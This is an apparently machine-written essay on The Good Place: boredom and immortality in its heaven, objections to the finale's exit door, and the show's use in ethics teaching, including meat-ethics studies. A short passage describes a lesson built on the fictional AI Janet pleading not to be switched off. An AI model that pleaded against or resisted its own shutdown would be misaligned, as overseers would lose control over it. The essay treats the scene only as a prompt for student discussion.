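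August Gorman takes a middle position in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*. Gorman notes that the boredom of watching *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row passes after a few months, but by the hundredth viewing a person may have nothing left to find in the film. On this view, pleasant activities alone don't cure boredom, because a bored person needs something that seems worth doing. Some projects might never run out. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can always try again. But nobody knows in advance whether their interest would last for ever, so nobody should be confident about taking an elixir of immortality.

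The residents' boredom in "Patty" looks like the kind that passes, by Gorman's distinction. They revive within moments of hearing about the door, although it adds nothing to what they can do in the real Good Place. They had not run out of things worth doing, since Hypatia immediately finds something she wants to do there and could have done it all along if she had been able to take an interest.

Todd May, who advised the series, gives death a bigger role. In the finale he appears as himself and quotes his own book: "Mortality offers meaning to the events of our lives", a line recorded by Spirituality & Practice. On this view, people have to decide what is important because their time is short. Williams's argument is different, because desires take a long time to run out, while a lack of deadlines would affect an immortal from the first day. May's argument also fits the door poorly, since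 residents may stay for as long as they like and so never have to choose between philosophy and go-karts.

The uncertainty that Gorman describes justifies the door better. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined choosing each week between another week of life and a painless death, and said he would take the week. Fischer would too, every time, and calls this equivalent to choosing to live for ever, but a person who decides weekly can stop. An irreversible elixir carries some chance of an infinitely bad future, and Gorman points out that even a 3% chance of one has an expected value of minus infinity. With an exit, a bad future lasts only until the person leaves. People who expect to enjoy eternity therefore have as much reason to want the door as people who expect to hate it, and neither group has to believe death gives life meaning.

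Pamela Hieronymi, the other philosopher who advised the series, rejects the finale's view of death. She told Deseret News that she doesn't see why removing life's limit would suddenly deprive it of meaning, and that "Tahani got the right answer". Fischer and Ben Mitchell-Yellin distinguish desires for one's own experiences, such as eating a warm cookie, from desires for how things go for somebody else. This distinction helps explain why Tahani's answer might last. Her list of skills was about herself, and she finished it, but her new work lasts as long as people keep dying and needing tests, and each of them is different.

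The novelist Brandon Sanderson also prefers Tahani's ending. In *The Strangely Melancholy Ending to The Good Place*, he finds it sad that love, friendship and service aren't enough for most of the characters, but he credits the writers with making Tahani and the immortals exceptions. Michael, however, is a poor example of a contented immortal. He has useful work until the new system runs so well that the Judge cancels their meetings, and then he doesn't know what to do with himself. Tahani could face the same problem if she ran out of people to help.

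### Fun theory

More than seven years before the series began, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published blog posts about what would make life worth living once its obvious problems were solved. He called the subject fun theory. He asked, among other things, whether people would ever run out of fun, and his answers emphasized effort and learning far more than death.

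"Complex Novelty" (2008) opens with a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man who lives as software has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000. Yudkowsky wants people to have new experiences that teach them something new, which this man lacks. Once somebody knows the general method for solving a type of puzzle, another puzzle of that type adds little. A mind that becomes quicker gets bored sooner, but it can also take on problems it couldn't understand before. "31 Laws of Fun" (2009) turns this into advice for designing a utopia. People should grow more intelligent at a pace that lets them absorb the change. A good future should also clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, since making a game easier doesn't always improve it.

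By those standards, the committee did almost everything wrong. It removed difficulty along with drudgery, and it left the residents' minds as they were or let them decay. It kept trying to fix the problem by adding variety, such as unicorns with bigger horns, which taught the residents nothing.

"In Praise of Boredom" (2009) explains why Yudkowsky would not simply get rid of boredom. A simple reward-seeker would try its options until it knew which gave the most reward, then choose that one for ever. Human boredom keeps people looking for new things even after they have found something excellent. In "Value is Fragile", published the same month, he imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might spend the rest of time replaying one perfectly tuned experience. He argued that an artificial intelligence with almost the right values could still produce a future worth almost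 nothing.

Hypatia's situation is nearly the reverse. She can still feel bored, so she can tell Chidi that something has gone wrong, while a mind without boredom would have no complaint. The committee fits Yudkowsky's thesis better, because it shaped a whole world around one human value, getting what one wishes for, and neglected effort and growth. The damage can still be reversed because the residents have kept the values that the committee ignored, whereas in the future Yudkowsky feared, nobody would be left who wanted anything better.

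In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more direct solution, in which a sufficiently advanced civilisation alters people's brains so that they never feel bored. Boredom would then be no objection to a perfect world. The best reply uses Bostrom's own distinction between feeling bored and having a monotonous life. A treatment that removed only the feeling would leave Hypatia cheerful, but still drinking milkshakes and unable to remember philosophy. A subtler treatment might keep boredom, so that it still drove people towards new things, but prevent it from turning into numbness. Nobody in the series suggests this treatment, and neither Hypatia's speech nor Yudkowsky's argument gives any reason to refuse it.

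The characters consider erasing the residents' memories so that old pleasures would feel new. Chidi rejects this as a Bad Place tactic, although the system he has just devised for the newly dead relies on wiping memories. Gorman gives better reasons for caution. People who knew about the erasure might find it futile to master chess a second time. If they forgot the erasure too, they might lose so much of their past that it would be unclear whether the same person had survived. A milder version, in which residents agreed to forget a favourite novel, would hardly threaten anyone's identity.

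Surprisingly, the characters never discuss making human minds grow, even though Janet and Derek both improve with every reboot, and Mindy has rebooted Derek more than 150 million times by the finale. The humans grow morally and learn new skills, but they seem to keep roughly the intelligence they had on Earth. The finale does bring back difficulty, since Tahani learns carpentry when she could simply ask for a table, and Jason needs thousands of attempts to win his perfect game. But these goals have an end, and none of the humans takes up a problem that gets harder as they get better at it. The finale therefore shows that people can finish a finite set of goals, but not whether they would finish the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

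A simpler explanation for the dull heaven may be that utopias are hard to describe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly" (2021) that this difficulty tends to make them sound dull, uniform and alien. A story needs conflict, and any one picture of a good life leaves out most of what different people want. On this view, the residents' boredom reflects the difficulty of writing about paradise rather than a flaw in paradise itself. The best answer for the series is that its claim is about the residents' own experience, and Hypatia is bored however interesting her life might look to an audience.

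But Hypatia is bored because the writers made her bored. Schur told an interviewer that however great things are, "if they go on forever they will get boring", so he started from the conclusion that the episode dramatises. The finale supports Karnofsky in another way, because its writers make paradise attractive mostly by filling it with things viewers already know, such as dinners, old friends and woodwork. Hieronymi, who sees no need for lives to end, agrees that a television series would become meaningless if it never ended.

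### Objections to the door

The most common complaint is that going through the door is suicide. G. L. Ford, writing in Book and Film Globe, asks what else to call it when characters who have reached equanimity choose to stop existing. Christianity Today's *Why "The Good Place" didn't end in a good place* sums up the message as "death wins", since the door destroys the relationships the characters built over four seasons. Some readers who replied to Ford said the finale had distressed them because it reminded them of their own suicidal feelings or those of people close to them.

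The best answer is that the usual reasons for preventing suicide don't apply to Chidi. On Earth, despair often lifts, and death takes away years the person would have been glad to have. Chidi isn't in despair, and he has already had all the time he wanted. He could also wait another thousand years to see whether he changed his mind. This defends his choice within the story, but it is a weaker answer to the viewers who wrote to Ford. The finale films a self-chosen death in beautiful light and makes it feel complete, and somebody in a crisis may recognise that feeling without sharing any of the circumstances that make it trustworthy for Chidi.

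Ford's second complaint is that Eleanor rejects a rule that Chidis must stay because leaving makes Eleanors sad, but nobody seriously considers a rule that Chidis shouldn't make Eleanors sad by leaving. By Scanlon's test, though, the burdens on Chidi and Eleanor differ greatly. A duty to stay would bind Chidi for eternity, whereas Eleanor's grief, however deep, leaves her able to help Mindy and Michael and eventually to feel complete herself. Chidi also took her feelings into account by staying long after he was ready to leave.

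Chidi's image of the wave is harder to defend as an argument. Ford objects that water doesn't make choices or love anyone, and Church Life Journal objects that if Chidi was only a shape in the water, Eleanor's grief is a mistake she should correct. Time's critic thought the image worked better as something to meditate on than as a theory to test. Taken that way, it can console Eleanor without implying that she has lost nothing.

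Religious critics have a different explanation for why everyone leaves. Schlesinger, who calls the door "cosmic euthanasia", draws on Augustine's distinction between things to use and things to enjoy for their own sake. He argues that only God, being infinite, can satisfy people for ever, so a heaven that contains only finite goods, even deep love, must eventually disappoint. He therefore thinks the door is the best ending available to a story without God. Church Life Journal similarly attributes the characters' wish to move on to a desire that no finite thing can satisfy.

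Williams set a similarly high standard when he wrote that eternity would require something that made boredom unthinkable, though unlike Schlesinger he had no candidate. But an endless life doesn't obviously need a single infinite good. If a painter always has another painting to attempt, no single one has to satisfy her forever, just as a sequence of whole numbers can go on without end though every number in it is finite. A believer can reply that the painter would tire of painting itself, but there is no evidence either way, since nobody has painted for even two hundred years. The finale also fits poorly with the idea of a restless heart, because Jason sits in the forest for ages and wants only to give Janet her necklace.

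## How the series is used to teach ethics

Hieronymi and May, the two philosophers who disagree about the final door, came to the series by different routes. Schur emailed Hieronymi, who teaches at UCLA, about a year before the first episode. He had found a paper on her website about a puzzle in Aristotle, who thought people become virtuous by practising what virtuous people do. The puzzle is why repetition would change the motive of someone who practises generosity for a reward. Eleanor starts in this position, since she asks for lessons to stay out of the Bad Place.

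In *Q&A* (Mazzucato, 2018), Hieronymi said that she and Schur talked for about three hours, much of it about his points system. She also introduced him to the work of Scanlon, who had supervised her dissertation and whose book later gave an episode its title. For the second season she visited the writers' room, where she taught the trolley problem and discussed how Chidi might improve a demon. She told a class at the University of Notre Dame that she sat out the third season, returned for the fourth to talk about blame, and never saw final scripts.

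May was invited because one of the writers had read his short book on death. For the second season he had three Skype sessions with Schur on death, existentialism and some moral questions, according to Blog of the APA's *Philosophy on TV* (2017). Schur later began sending him scripts to check the philosophy, as The Echo's *Philosophy Professor Todd May and 'The Good Place'* recounts, and May spent a day in the writers' room for the third season and another after that. He told Imaginary Worlds that "Janet(s)" was the hardest episode he advised on.

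The advisers supplied ideas, but Schur decided how to use them. He already believed that people become better in communities, and he told Maloney and Kavanaugh, in *'The Good Place' Writers Are Getting Actual Forking Philosophy Lessons*, that he was looking for philosophy to support this, "which is a pretty classic move". So the prominence of Scanlon's book is not evidence that the writers had compared his theory with competing ones.

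### From lecture to scene

The second-season episode "The Trolley Problem" grew out of the lecture Hieronymi gives in her introductory course. The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original case, in which the driver makes the choice. Asia Ferrin, a philosopher quoted in American University's *The Tao of The Good Place*, says the problem creates a conflict between two seemingly obvious beliefs, that it is better if fewer people die and that we shouldn't take part in killing.

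In *How a UCLA philosophy professor helped construct 'The Good Place'* (Wolf, 2018), Hieronymi described how she and Schur first worked on the show's themes. Her trolley lesson followed the same method of testing ideas against cases. Students usually say at once that the driver should steer toward the one person instead of the five. She then changes one detail, such as whether the driver knows one of the victims, or whether the person alone on the track is a surgeon who saves lives. Because everything else stays fixed, any change in the verdict must come from the new detail. In a famous variation, a doctor could save five patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. Most people reject this, although the numbers are the same, so they must care about something besides how many people survive.

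In Michael's simulation, Chidi's friend Henry is on the track and boasts about his boots just before the trolley hits him. The victims aren't real, but they die messily. Chidi panics, debates the details and often tries to act when it is already too late. Josh Siegal, one of the writers, told the Daily Bruin that he looked for the comedy in Chidi's discomfort.

The staging adds time pressure to the lecture and restores the violence of the thought experiment. The trolley keeps moving while Chidi thinks, whereas a student at a desk has no deadline. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, told Purdom in *4 Philosophy Professors Weigh In* that there is "something very violent about the thought experiment itself", which she had not considered until she saw the gory version.

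The trolley scene is a worse test of moral principles than the lecture. It brings in speed, blood and a friend all at once, so nobody can tell which of them is affecting Chidi. If he freezes, he may only be frightened, since a driver can believe he ought to steer and still fail to do it. Many philosophers think the problem has a right answer, although the episode includes the line "there's no right answer" and *The Good Place* presents this as the problem's attraction. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, says the driver should steer, and other people's difficulty in accepting this doesn't show that it is false.

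### Proferes's lesson

In September 2025, Proferes described how he teaches the off-switch scene in a course called Ethics and Social Data Science. Before showing the clip, he asks students whether they would ever feel bad about turning off a computer. Most say no, explaining that computers aren't alive, don't feel pain and are property.

After showing the clip, Proferes asks his students why Eleanor and Chidi hesitate, given that Janet is just a computer. He also asks whether the students would hesitate and, if so, why. They often mention Janet's capacity to grow, her apparent wish to go on living and her vivid pleas. In the Blog of the APA, Proferes compares the clip to a Rorschach test, the inkblot test in which people's answers are supposed to reveal something about themselves.

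It helps that the students have already given three reasons for not caring about a computer. Two of them apply to Janet, who says that she isn't alive and feels no pain. Students who hesitate to switch her off must either find a better reason for switching off computers without a qualm or decide that their hesitation is a mistake.

Proferes then uses Bentham's argument about animals to introduce sentience. He asks whether machines that could have good or bad experiences would also deserve the status of "moral agents." The more usual term here would be "moral patients," since Bentham's point about suffering concerns those whom others can wrong. An agent is someone who can be responsible for doing wrong, and a baby is a patient long before it is an agent.

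At this stage students often object that Janet announced the trick in advance. Proferes leaves the question open that day and assigns readings on the moral status of AI, anthropomorphism, and philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just like conscious people but experience nothing. The zombies make the problem harder. Janet's warning casts doubt on one performance, but a zombie would always behave normally, so watching it for longer wouldn't show that it lacked experience.

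The lesson leaves open whether Janet feels anything and how people should treat her while they are unsure. Proferes describes what students discuss after watching the clip, but he doesn't report how many change their minds, so his account doesn't show what they learn.

### Other courses and books

Several other teachers use the series to get newcomers interested. Emily Shreve screens the pilot in a first-year seminar at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and says in EdSurge's *Can a Sitcom Teach Philosophy?* (2019) that the 20-minute episode fits well into a 75-minute class. Her students then discuss what ethics is and why it is relevant to them. May also presented a series of short videos, "Mother Forkin' Morals", which Blog of the APA's *Mother Forkin Morals* (2019) describes as for people with no background in philosophy and probably no interest in it. Some professors have emailed him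 to say they use the videos in class.

In autumn 2019, the University of Notre Dame offered a one-credit course built around the series. *The Good Class* lists five 90-minute meetings and a session with Schur. The 17 students came from philosophy and from film, television and theatre, and they studied how Schur pitched and produced the show as well as the theories behind it. At American University, Ferrin had graduate students in her Ethical Theory seminar write midterm papers about the show.

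Steven Benko, who teaches with the series at Meredith College in North Carolina, values it partly because Eleanor and Tahani come to understand themselves by studying philosophy. In the college's *Making Aristotle Accessible*, he said that students need to see women being "active agents in their own creation". Benko and Andrew Pavelich also edited the essay collection *The Good Place and Philosophy* (2019). A separate book chapter, *The Good Place as Philosophy*, treats the series as making its own arguments about whether an afterlife is desirable.

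Teachers outside philosophy also use the series. van Esch, Tarr and Frye (2023), in *'The Good Place' in Your Classroom*, recommend clips of Chidi's short lectures to management ethics teachers. The Christian Research Institute's *Using NBC’s The Good Place in Conversational Apologetics* uses the points system to open conversations about the common belief that people reach heaven by doing more good than bad.

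Schur's book *How to Be Perfect* (2022) introduces general readers to the main moral theories through everyday questions, beginning with whether to punch a friend in the face for no reason. May collaborated on the book, according to Summify's *Todd May*.

### Whether ethics lessons make anyone better

In the series, Eleanor takes ethics lessons and becomes a good person. Chidi knows far more ethics than she does but improves less, though he also has less room to improve. Errol Lord, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university magazine Omnia that Chidi shows the danger of thinking about things only through theory. Lord still credits philosophy with part of Eleanor's progress, because it directed her attention to things that mattered. Chidi in turn learned from her to attend to the situation in front of him.

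The end of the second season is a rough test of what Eleanor gets from the lessons. Back on Earth after narrowly escaping death, she becomes a committed environmental activist without any teaching. Then she gets bored and skips a strategy meeting to see a Taylor Swift reggae cover band. She does better after she finds Chidi, but he brings her friendship as well as philosophy, so viewers can't separate their effects. Chidi's being in the Bad Place doesn't show that studying ethics failed him, because nobody had reached the Good Place for 521 years.

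Hieronymi told the Notre Dame class that philosophy and repeating good acts can make a person consistent, but that becoming good also takes empathy. Robison-Greene thinks the characters grow through their dealings with one another. Some evidence suggests that other people's attitudes affect conduct. An essay published by KQED describes a study across 56 schools in which well-connected students took a public stand against conflict, and conflict among students fell. Lessons may still be useful, because a class can also change what students think their peers approve of.

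In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether a real lesson on the ethics of eating meat changed how much meat students bought. Cokelet and Singer expected students who took the lesson to buy less. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, since his earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemned eating meat more than other professors did but reported eating about as much.

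The study covered 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, and the rest read one about giving to charity. Each group had a 50-minute discussion and could watch a related video. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. The share of these that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

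This change is small but surprising after a single lesson, and it seems to have lasted at least several weeks. It came mostly from many students buying somewhat less meat. Only two were clearly vegetarian, and one of them had already been buying no meat before the class. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But students' opinions correlated only weakly with what they bought (−0.13), so they may not have changed their diets simply because the argument persuaded them.

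There are other reasons for caution. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and every teaching assistant who taught the meat material was a vegetarian. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Among those who redeemed it, 10% of each group chose something without meat, but only a third of the students redeemed their vouchers, too few to rule out a small effect. The charity lesson may have backfired, since students who had read that spending on luxuries is wrong were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid it.

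Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the lesson with 730 students and with teaching assistants whose diets varied. Only some sections saw a film with footage from factory farms. Among the 113 students with purchase records, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while a comparison group from outside the classes showed no drop. Students' opinions shifted about as much without the film as with it, even among students whose teaching assistants said they ate meat. The film may have had some further effect on what students bought.

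Both studies support a modest version of the series' claim, that an ethics lesson can change a specific habit. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat eating partly because, unlike kindness, it is easy to count. Eleanor becomes more honest, generous and brave, but nobody has shown that a course can do that. Chidi, an ethics professor whose expertise doesn't make him behave better, is more realistic. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on matters such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. One philosopher has suggested that studying ethics may already have changed them as undergraduates.

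No published study appears to have measured what people learn from *The Good Place*. May said in 2017 that people could probably watch it without noticing the philosophy. The nearest evidence on conduct is *Other-focus versus self-focus* (Janicke-Bowles, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 147 people. Those who watched television about things greater than oneself donated more money than those who watched shows with less of this theme. The experiment did not test whether explicit lessons in ethics add anything.

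Moral learning is difficult to measure. Friend, Nyhout and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Understanding and Media*, point out that many tests of moral reasoning use dilemmas like the trolley problem, which may be too unrealistic to predict how people reason in ordinary life. Other tests ask people to rate reasons written by someone else, which is easier than thinking of their own. Friend and colleagues also describe a review of 180 studies of reading fiction, which found small cognitive benefits overall but little or no benefit for moral thinking.

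Proferes's lesson would be a convenient place to start because he already asks students for their view before he shows the clip. Half the students could watch Janet beg while the other half read about the same situation. A few weeks later, both groups could explain in their own words how they would treat a machine that might be able to suffer.
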